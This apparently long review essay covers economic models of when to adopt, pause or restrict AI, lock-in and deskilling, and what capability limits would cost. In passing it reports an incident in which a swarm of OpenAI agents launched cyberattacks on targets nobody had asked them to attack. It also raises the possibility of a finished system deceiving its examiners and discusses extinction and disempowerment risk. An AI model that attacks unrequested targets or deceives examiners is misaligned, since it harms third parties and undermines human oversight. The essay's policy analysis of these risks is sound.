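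The example assumes that one period is enough to find out for certain whether the technology is harmful. If a year of tests would expose a harmful technology only half the time, and there is no substitute, waiting is never the best choice. It is better to adopt the technology at once if the risk is below 40 percent, and never to adopt it if the risk is above 40 percent. No level of risk justifies waiting unless the tests would catch more than 62.5 percent of harmful technologies. Anyone who proposes a pause in AI development on these grounds therefore needs a good idea of what people would learn during it.

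Kaivanto cites a 2000 paper by Gollier and colleagues in which more scientific uncertainty about pollutants that build up over time should make people more careful only under certain conditions. One is that people's tendency to save more when the future becomes uncertain must be at least twice as strong, on the standard economic measures, as their dislike of risk.

### Adopting a technology slowly

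Governments can let some industries adopt a new technology before others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one at a different time. The new one improves faster, but it may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks, and nobody knows at first whether it will.

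Their numerical example makes these assumptions:

- There is a 20 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster at some point, which is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.
- If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive.
- A disaster does damage worth one to five times the output of each industry that uses the technology.
- Half of those industries can't switch back, so the damage continues.

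Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. By Bayes's rule, an initial probability of 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is therefore to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Adoption is slow at first and then speeds up. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, every industry adopts the new one after about 40 years.

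If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a few years' delay at the start matters less.

These waiting times are long partly because of two assumptions about what is lost by waiting. The first is that the old and new technologies are equally good at the start, so nothing is lost at first by giving up the new one. In the slower case, the formula implies that no industry should use the new technology for the first 18 years, by which time it is 11 percent better than the old one. In the faster case, the first industries start using it after about nine years. For people whose work already depends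 on AI, the old methods are not nearly as good a substitute.

The other assumption is that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. An industry that starts 30 years late gets the latest version immediately and loses only the output of those 30 years. Solar panels got cheaper because people bought them, and if AI improves in the same way, a long delay would lose more output than the model predicts. The model also doesn't work for growth above its 4 percent discount rate, including the double-digit growth that some people forecast for AI, because the future would then be infinitely valuable.

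The results for private companies depend less on the exact numbers. Firms ignore the part of the damage that falls on other people, so they adopt the technology too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong industries first. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax at the same rate for every industry would slow adoption without correcting the order. Taxes set separately for each industry could correct it, but a government would need to know a great deal about each one. A simpler policy is to bar the technology until a set date from the industries where it could do the most harm, and allow it elsewhere. Regulators have taken a similar approach to hazardous chemicals, restricting them use by use.

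### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by use. A laboratory can test whether a medicine is toxic, but it is much less able to show what happens when millions of students use chatbots. Some may lose interest in their work, while others may learn more from the tutoring. If such harms appear only when people use a technology, delaying its use postpones both its benefits and the discovery of the harms.

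Suppose a technology again yields 10 a period but, if it is harmful, does 50 of damage in each period of use and none after people give it up. One period of full use reveals whether it is harmful. Someone who could learn nothing would adopt it only if the probability of harm, *p*, were below 20 percent. With learning, adoption is worth 10 − 50*p* in the first period and 10 × (1 − *p*) in the second, and the total is positive if *p* is below 33 percent. (The formula in Gans's draft gives 50 percent, apparently because of a sign error.) So at a risk of 25 percent it makes sense to adopt the technology to find out whether it is harmful, even though on average it does more harm than good in the first period.

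The result changes if people can't withdraw the technology, perhaps because they have come to depend on it. With the same numbers, full adoption is best only below a risk of 11 percent. Between 11 and about 23 percent, it is best to adopt the technology on a limited scale and see what happens:

| Probability of harm | Best scale in the first period, if nobody can learn | Best scale, if use reveals harm |
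|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 71% |
| 22% | None | 44% |
| 30% | None | None |

According to Gans, learning by use speeds up adoption when adoption is reversible. When it isn't, someone fairly optimistic should slow down, and someone fairly pessimistic should allow more than they otherwise would.

Gans is most convincing on harms that appear quickly and that people can recover from, such as misinformation or disruption in schools. Asbestos was used for decades before the cancers it caused became obvious, so one period of use would have taught regulators very little. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Gans sets aside such extreme risks and concentrates on harms similar to those people feared from the internet.

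Gans also concludes that spending to limit the damage, for example on better computer security, makes early adoption safer but makes the knowledge gained from it less valuable, because less is at stake. He wants governments to fund AI designs that companies neglect, because regulators will need an alternative for people to switch to if the dominant design turns out to be harmful.

### Growth against extinction

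*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) deals directly with extinction. In its simplest model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a small chance of killing everyone. People choose how long to run AI, and once they switch it off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

How much risk would justify waiting depends on how much people value their lives compared with what they can buy. American agencies' estimates of the value of a statistical life imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or about six times the $40,000 that person consumes in a year. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent a year, the expected loss from running the AI for another year is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. The gain is 10 percent of a year's consumption, so it is worth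 continuing until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra money. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, however rich people already are. If γ is 2 or more, satisfaction has an upper limit that no amount of money can raise. Jones obtains these results for a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent:

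| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the best choice in all three cases is never to start, because each additional year brings a loss equivalent to 12 percent of consumption and a gain of only 10 percent. Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up", so the useful finding is how much the best choice changes between two risk levels that nobody can tell apart.

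When γ is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit, which matters most for the largest growth forecasts. Even a forecast of explosive growth does not justify a very large risk. If γ is 2 and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, an average American already gets six-sevenths of the satisfaction that infinite wealth would bring. It would be reasonable to accept a one-off extinction risk of up to about 14 percent to gain the last seventh. If γ is 3, the maximum falls to about 8 percent.

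People with less money have more to gain from AI. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, that person would want the AI to run, while the average American would want it switched off. Jones makes the same point about the poorest countries, though a risk of extinction falls on every country, whatever it prefers.

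Safety doesn't improve with time in this model, so people learn nothing by waiting. Houlden (2024) extended the model to study pauses. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed that a pause was best in some cases the original calculation had missed.

Jones's caution has an important exception when AI also helps people live longer. The gain is then measured in years of life, as the loss is, and it doesn't shrink as people get richer. Someone who cared only about their expected number of years could reasonably accept a 50 percent chance of dying if surviving would double their remaining years.

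### Living for 1,400 years

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his whole argument on the prospect of longer lives. He is best known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and he does not withdraw that warning in the paper. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine.

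The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence under human control could keep everybody's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching it now rather than never increases life expectancy when

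(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. The threshold is much lower if the medical benefits are smaller. If people gained only 20 extra years, it would be 33 percent.

The choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. In the next version of the model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. Bostrom's formula gives these best waiting times, in years:

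| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

Waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The longest delays are justified when research moves at an intermediate speed or when the initial risk is very high.

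The formula also implies that if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19 percent, whatever it was at the start. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But during that year about 2.4 percent of people would die of ordinary causes that the new medicine would have prevented, and each would lose an 81 percent chance of a very long life. Multiplying those two figures also gives a loss of about two points.

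The acceptable risk under this rule depends on how long a person expects to live. An 80-year-old with eight years left should want a launch once the risk is below 54 percent, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, such as the sick and the very poor, would shorten the best delay for the world as a whole.

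Further versions change the timing, but the main result holds. If people discount future years of life at 3 percent a year, the 9.4 years in the table becomes about 11. Bostrom also finds that delays get somewhat longer if people are reluctant to gamble with the years they already have, and shorter if quality of life is better afterwards.

A more realistic version divides the work into two stages, before and after a system capable of superintelligence exists. Bostrom assumes that safety research is most productive just after the system is ready, when researchers can study it directly and use its abilities. He assumes that progress is very fast for some weeks or months, fast for another year or so, and slower after that. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before full use, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This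 conclusion depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress. If the finished system could deceive its examiners, or if it were dangerous even to build, an earlier pause would be more valuable.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely and averaging 50 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail, so a single pass would lower the average from 50 to about 20 percent, even before counting the improvement. A system that keeps passing goes into use within a year or two, while one that keeps failing waits longer. As in the example of the two periods, the best plan is therefore a rule that depends on the evidence rather than a fixed date. The rule helps only if the people in charge would hold back a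 system that failed.

Bostrom is also wary of pauses in practice. One that comes too early could discredit the idea of pausing, and one that exempts the armed forces could shift AI development towards weapons. Bostrom prefers a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

### Objections to Bostrom

The paper counts only the interests of people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this strange from a writer whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Extinction would prevent all those lives, and most people presumably care at least a little whether humanity continues. Haggstrom also worries that policymakers will take the paper's result as advice.

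Even a little concern for humanity's survival justifies a much longer wait. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity safer would wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 6 percent instead of 19. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait even longer. If other catastrophes have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove that danger, the loss from waiting a year is 0.1 percent instead of 2.4. It is then best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 1 percent, after around 38 years. Bostrom himself argued in a 2003 paper that very long delays could be worthwhile from this point of view.

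In replies to critics online, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more complicated morality and was worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. That is true, but governments and voters can favor spending little on future generations without being willing to accept a 19 percent chance of extinction.

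A second objection is that the short delays depend on a very large medical benefit, such as the 1,400 years. Nobody has shown that ageing can be stopped, or that everyone would get the treatment if it could. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the best time to launch in the 10 percent column would be when the risk had fallen to about 6 percent, not 19. If the risk started at 20 percent, that would mean waiting 11 years instead of eight months.

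Medical progress without superintelligence might also provide some of the benefit, which would reduce the loss from waiting. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, about as many lives would be lost in a 50-year wait as in a wait of less than ten years now. Critics complained that the paper treats such progress as a side case and never estimates how likely it is.

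The harshest criticism starts from a footnote in which Bostrom notes that the 97 percent could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the simplest model treats a 97 percent chance that everybody dies as equal to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the second choice monstrous. Yet it leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about the future should think the first choice is worse.

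Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would increase life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that the later versions account for more. He also thought that killing people at random might be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers were the same. In the second choice, people's fates are also extremely unequal, which matters to those who care about fair outcomes as well as fair chances. These are reasonable points about the second choice, but they don't make the first one better. They also support the critics' broader complaint that average life expectancy leaves out most of what people would object to.

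Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery leaves out consent, among other things. Patients decide for themselves whether to have an operation, but with AI somebody else would decide for them. Haggstrom thinks that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, most would refuse even 1 percent and find the idea absurd. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a permanent ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

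### When nobody knows the risk

All these models need a probability of disaster, and for AI nobody has a reliable one. Kaivanto's approach is to ask how good the evidence is, and how the cost of being wrong in one direction compares with the cost of being wrong in the other. The comparison is a ratio:

*R* = (probability it is safe × extra cost of restricting something safe) ÷ (probability it is harmful × extra cost of allowing something harmful)

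When *R* is very small, the best choice is to restrict the technology immediately, whatever the current tests show. Kaivanto calls this a red light. When *R* is very large, the best choice is to allow the technology immediately, which is a green light. Values in between give an amber light, which means allowing limited use and watching the evidence.

Suppose the solvent that might do 1,000 of damage a year has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. With no substitute, a ban costs 100 a year and *R* is 1. With a good substitute, a ban costs 5 and *R* is about 0.05. Now suppose the only available test is weak, with harmful products scoring on average just one standard deviation higher than safe ones. With no substitute, the best cut-off restricts 31 percent of safe products and 69 percent of harmful ones, so the test result matters. With the substitute, the best cut-off restricts more than 99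 percent of both. The regulator might as well skip the test and ban the solvent, because banning it by mistake would cost only 5 a year.

A better test would make the evidence worth considering again. If harmful products scored three standard deviations higher than safe ones, the best cut-off with the substitute would restrict only 32 percent of safe products and still catch more than 99 percent of harmful ones. Kaivanto also uses the model to explain why people who distrust the science split into opposing camps. If the tests are worthless, the decision depends entirely on whether *R* is above or below 1. One group thinks a mistaken restriction would be worse and wants no rules, while the other thinks a mistaken permission would be worse and wants AI development shut down.

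Governments have tried to build the amber option into regulation through regulatory sandboxes. A company may try out a product on a limited scale for a limited time, often about six months, while officials watch. The limits keep the possible damage small, and both sides learn how much harm a mistake would do. Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox for AI medical devices in May 2024. A sandbox can work for a product with a known purpose, such as a program that reads X-rays, but Kaivanto doubts that it would work for the general-purpose model behind the program, whose uses are open-ended.

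## Does AI become harder to control as people come to depend on it?

Waiting for better evidence helps only if governments can still act when the evidence arrives. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that they often can't. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

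Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the social changes they would bring. Seventy years later the effects were plain, but whole cities depended on cars. But some harms are foreseen early. A chemist warned about leaded petrol in 1922, before many drivers had used it, yet governments took half a century to act.

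### How lock-in builds

Investment, habits and skills build up around a technology until abandoning it becomes expensive. Collingridge called this process entrenchment, and economists usually call it lock-in. Much of the expense comes from having to change other technologies that were adapted to it. Anyone who wants to replace petrol cars also has to replace filling stations and refineries and retrain mechanics.

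Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that researchers who cite the dilemma rarely discuss the rest of Collingridge's work, which describes several other obstacles to controlling technology. Competing firms or countries may focus on improving one design and stop looking for alternatives. Experts may also defend a technology too readily when its makers fund their research. The lead industry funded the laboratory of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, and his findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

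Large projects are especially hard to correct. Collingridge studied nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, which took years to build, needed a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure. He also described a "hedging circle" in electricity supply. Planners who feared shortages built power stations to meet high forecasts, consumers used the extra power, and the rise in demand seemed to prove the forecasts right. Similarly, if AI companies build data centres for the demand they expect and then offer cheap or free services to fill them, people could end up using more AI partly because the data centres exist.

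### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge advised choosing options that let people discover a mistake quickly and correct it at little expense. This favours low fixed costs, and many small units over a few large ones. The models of waiting all require a probability of disaster, but Collingridge thought nobody could know this for a new technology, and that people should therefore prepare to be wrong.

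Staying flexible costs money, though. Suppose a company can hand all its customer service to AI, or keep some trained staff as well. Relying on AI alone saves 10, but reversing that decision would cost 500, compared with 50 if the company had kept some staff. Keeping the staff is then worth the money if the chance of having to reverse is more than about 2 percent.

Croy objects that Collingridge's own view of ignorance rules out this kind of calculation. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, so nobody could have judged how much flexibility was worth buying. Croy suggests making sure that some, though not necessarily all, of the designs under development are easy to correct. He also points out that people usually know something about a technology's future effects. In 1990 the effects of electric cars were much easier to forecast than those of cars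 had been in 1908.

Genus and Stirling put more weight on who makes the decisions. Collingridge wanted governments to move in small steps, to keep debating technologies even after they were established, and to share power among groups that could each veto a decision. But he did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects, or how the weaker ones would be heard. Genus and Stirling also see a tension between small steps and problems such as climate change, which seem to need large, fast changes. The same difficulty would arise if an AI system suddenly became dangerous. Vetoes can also protect an established technology, since its makers would presumably have a veto.

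Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but that governments can often manage it. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of regulation. Governments did fairly well when a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm, such as smoke from a new engine, though regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they eventually caught up. Governments also did well with aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are hard to predict, because competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. They had more trouble with technologies whose effects depend on how people use them, such as smartphones, and with loosely defined technologies, a group in which Parson includes AI.

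According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it can take only a few. Training happens in a few places, like nuclear power generation, while use can spread almost anywhere, like smartphones.

### Investment, users and influence

AI companies are already investing on the scale that worried Collingridge. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, warns that such infrastructure and its supply chains are costly to change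 once in place.

How much this matters depends on the restriction. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and would earn 150 if AI keeps improving, but only 90 with today's models. Before construction, a full ban and a limit on new models have the same effect. The owner doesn't build, and loses a profit of 50. After construction the two are very different:

| Restriction | Owner's loss if it comes before construction | Owner's loss if it comes after construction |
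|---|---|---|
| Full ban on AI | 50 | 150 |
| Limit on new models | 50 | 60 |

The owner would still fight the limit, because earning 90 from a building that cost 100 means losing money, perhaps borrowed money. Barnett notes that many of today's large investments assume continued progress.

The number of users has also grown. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. American users value AI tools more than they used to, but half of them would still give up the tools for a month for about $11. So the number of users greatly overstates how many people depend on AI.

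Companies that have rebuilt their software and working methods around AI probably depend on it more heavily. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep the legal right and physical means to switch off an AI system, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Its examples include finance, logistics and medicine. Little direct evidence shows how many organisations have reached this point. If Furman is right that only about one company in ten has worked out how to get a large gain from AI, most of the others could probably return to their old methods without much trouble.

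Barnett expects AI companies to gain political influence and to lobby against limits, perhaps using their own models to sway the public. But he classifies this influence as reversible, whereas he thinks society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse. He reserves his worst category, "almost impossible" to reverse, for developments such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

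Some people were calling AI unstoppable before many depended on it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, which stood to gain a great deal from AI, told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". At that stage, the obstacle to stopping AI was the money companies hoped to make, more than users' dependence on it.

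### Losing the skill to manage without AI

The substitute for an AI tool is often a person working without it. If that person's skills decline, *S* in the formula for the cost of precaution falls, so the cost of withdrawing the tool rises even if the tool hasn't improved.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The software highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors had it only on some days, and Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at the examinations done without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

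The observational study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, lists several weaknesses. The later group included fewer women, but that can't explain the fall, since the men in the study were more likely to have adenomas. A more serious problem is that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find. It is also unclear how the clinics chose the later patients. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

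If the fall in doctors' unaided detection rate is real, a few months of use could double the loss from withdrawing the software. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about a fifth. In Poland, that would raise the rate from 28 to 34 percent. Withdrawing the software would then lower the rate by 6 percentage points for doctors who had kept their skills, but by 12 for doctors whose unaided rate had dropped to 22 percent. This is a rough calculation that combines different groups of patients.

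Zhou's own hospital, by contrast, tried a similar system for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it. It is easy to stop using a tool that does little after a short trial.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes two studies from other professions. Accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks when they lost it. In a randomised trial at Anthropic, 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz about what they had learned, and the others 67 percent. Failing to learn a skill may matter more in the long run than losing one, because an experienced doctor who has become careless can probably recover within months, while someone who never learned the job would need years of training.

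One remedy is regular practice without AI. In a computer simulation, *The enrichment paradox* (2026) found that human skill settled at a level 2.7 times as high if AI was unavailable a quarter of the time. But the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days, and their detection rate apparently fell anyway. The researchers suggest that such tools can make doctors less motivated and focused, so perhaps these doctors had become less attentive rather than less able. If so, practice alone may not be enough.

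Language models might weaken more abilities than earlier tools did. Satellite navigation made people worse at finding their way, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that language models could weaken writing, judgment and critical reasoning together, even though people need those abilities to catch the models' mistakes. This is plausible, though nobody has yet measured a decline that broad.

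Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, treat dependence on AI as a safety problem in itself. They define "AI Lock-In" as relying on AI so heavily that people lose skills, become less able to function on their own, and are in trouble if the AI fails or becomes unavailable. They think this is already happening to individuals, societies and countries, and that a service failure or a geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. They support this with detailed scenarios, which are more useful for planning than for establishing how far lock-in has gone. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, go further and argue that people could gradually, and effectively permanently, lose their influence over society's main institutions.

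Preparing for AI failures would also make it cheaper to withdraw AI deliberately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and procedures tested in advance. These cost money every year, as Collingridge's flexible options do, but a bank or hospital may want them anyway in case its AI supplier has an outage.

### Attachment to a model

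When a model is withdrawn, some users lose something even if its replacement is more capable. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was free to use and more capable by most measures, and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested online, and some described GPT-4o as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology.

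OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could have been around 800,000 people. The figure understates the model's appeal, because most users did not pay and only paying users could choose it. Protests over the first withdrawal delayed the change by about six months but did not prevent it.

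A government that withdrew a popular model would face the same kind of protest. Unlike people harmed by a drug delay, people who lose a model know what they have lost, so withdrawal is politically harder than delay even when the lost benefits are the same.

### Does control also get easier with time?

GPT-4o may be an exception, because the American survey suggests that most users can switch models easily. They may still depend on AI in general, just as a smoker who will accept any brand depends on cigarettes.

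Knowledge of a technology also improves with time, as Collingridge's dilemma implies. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks a pause "made little sense" at the time. He argues that researchers would have had little to study, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

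Amodei now wants companies to slow down but not stop. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it helps build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He calls current models a gold mine for research and believes one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

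His argument fits the models of waiting, in which a delay is worthwhile only if people learn enough during it. People would have learned very little about the agents of 2026 by testing the AI models of 2023.

Amodei runs a company that a six-month pause in 2023 would have held back, and he considers only what researchers could have learned about alignment in that time. Governments could have used the six months to find out who owned the most powerful chips or to negotiate inspections with other countries, neither of which requires a capable model to study. Barnett recommends similar steps now because they cost relatively little and preserve the option of acting later. He also warns that nobody knows in advance where the point of no return lies, so a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late. Amodei is probably right that researchers would have learned little about alignment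 during a pause, but that was not a good reason for governments to put off preparing.

### Withdrawing AI or limiting new models

Dependence on AI raises the cost of banning it much more than the cost of holding back its next version. Suppose AI is worth 20 a year to a group of users and their old methods are worth 10. Five years later, AI is worth 100 to them, and the old methods are worth only 5 because the users are out of practice. The yearly cost of a full ban has risen from 10 to 95, not counting the cost of switching back.

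Now suppose a new model would add 10 a year in benefits at either date. Holding it back means forgoing 10 a year both times. Users keep their current model and the software and habits they have built around it. They can't have become attached to a model they have never used, or lost skills by relying on it.

A limit can still become more expensive for other reasons. If progress speeds up, as Amodei says it has, each year's new model may add 30 instead of 10. Companies may also have invested because they expected better models, as the owner of the data centre did.

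The loss from a limit also stays small only if the government sets it before release. Once people adopt a model, limiting it means taking it away from them. A government that hesitates for a year must then either accept the stronger model or withdraw it at a much greater loss. Withdrawal may not even be possible, because, as Barnett explains, no one has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone.

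Barnett's proposal would restrict training but let people keep using existing models, partly because this reduces the economic and political cost. But countries would need to be able to check that their rivals' data centres were running old models and not training new ones. If they couldn't trust the checks, Barnett writes, they might have to switch the chips off as a last resort. Users would then lose the existing models too, and a limit on new models would cost about as much as a ban.

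## What would be lost if only the most capable models were held back?

If inspectors can confirm that data centres are running old models and not training new ones, people under a capability limit lose only the frontier increment, which is the value of the best model they would have had without the limit minus the value of the best one it allows. A limit would spare most of AI's benefits only if this increment is small compared with the value of the models that remain.

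Nobody has directly measured the loss from holding back only the most capable models. The chatbot survey gives a rough upper limit on the loss to consumers, and tests of older and newer models on the same tasks show where the gain from newer models is large.

### A ceiling from the chatbot survey

The average payment that American users wanted for a month without AI rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Models improved a great deal in those eight months. Assume that the improvement caused the whole rise of $26.50, and that a government had frozen the quality of models in July 2025. The 98.78 million people who already used AI would then have lost

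$26.50 × 98.78 million × 12 = $31 billion a year

Losing every AI tool would have cost American users $172 billion a year, so the freeze would have cost about 18 percent as much.

The true share for these users is probably lower, because people also learned what chatbots were good for and companies built them into more products. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) gives an example from the middle of the period. Programming agents suddenly became far more useful when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but Thompson credits this more to changes in the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, than to the model itself. A limit on models would leave companies free to improve their harnesses. The average valuation also fell slightly after March 2026 while models kept improving, which again suggests that the true share is lower.

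The answers were hypothetical, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that any resulting bias probably affected both rounds, so the change between rounds is more reliable than the estimate from either one.

However, the $31 billion is an upper limit on only one part of the loss. It leaves out the 16.5 million people who started using AI between the two dates. If better models attracted all of them, the freeze would have cost the full $56 billion by which the total rose, or a third of $172 billion. It also misses gains to the heaviest users, because the calculation stops at $500. A programmer who already refused that sum in 2025 shows no gain in 2026, however much the tools improved, yet programmers are among the people most likely to notice a better model. Like the $172 billion, the $31 billion omits most of what employers gain. Both figures also omit the forecast gains in medicine and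 economic growth, most of which depend on models that don't exist yet.

### Cheaper models that are good enough

If only the most capable models were held back, the models people could still use would keep getting much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent. A company with a million such questions would have paid $300,000 for the first model and $400 for the second. The answers would be no better, but the company could afford uses that weren't worthwhile at the old price.

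The 13-fold figure is an average over very different cases. Earlier estimates in *The Price of Progress* (2025) run from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye also found that the price falls fastest, 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a score. Two years later it falls less than five-fold a year. Under a freeze no model would reach a new score, so the price of every permitted ability would fall more slowly as the ability aged. Subsidies may also explain some of the past fall. Nils Lehr, a reader, noted in a comment on the article that investors have let AI companies run large losses while they build the technology.

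Ordinary users have so far not had to wait long for frontier abilities. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best downloadable models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

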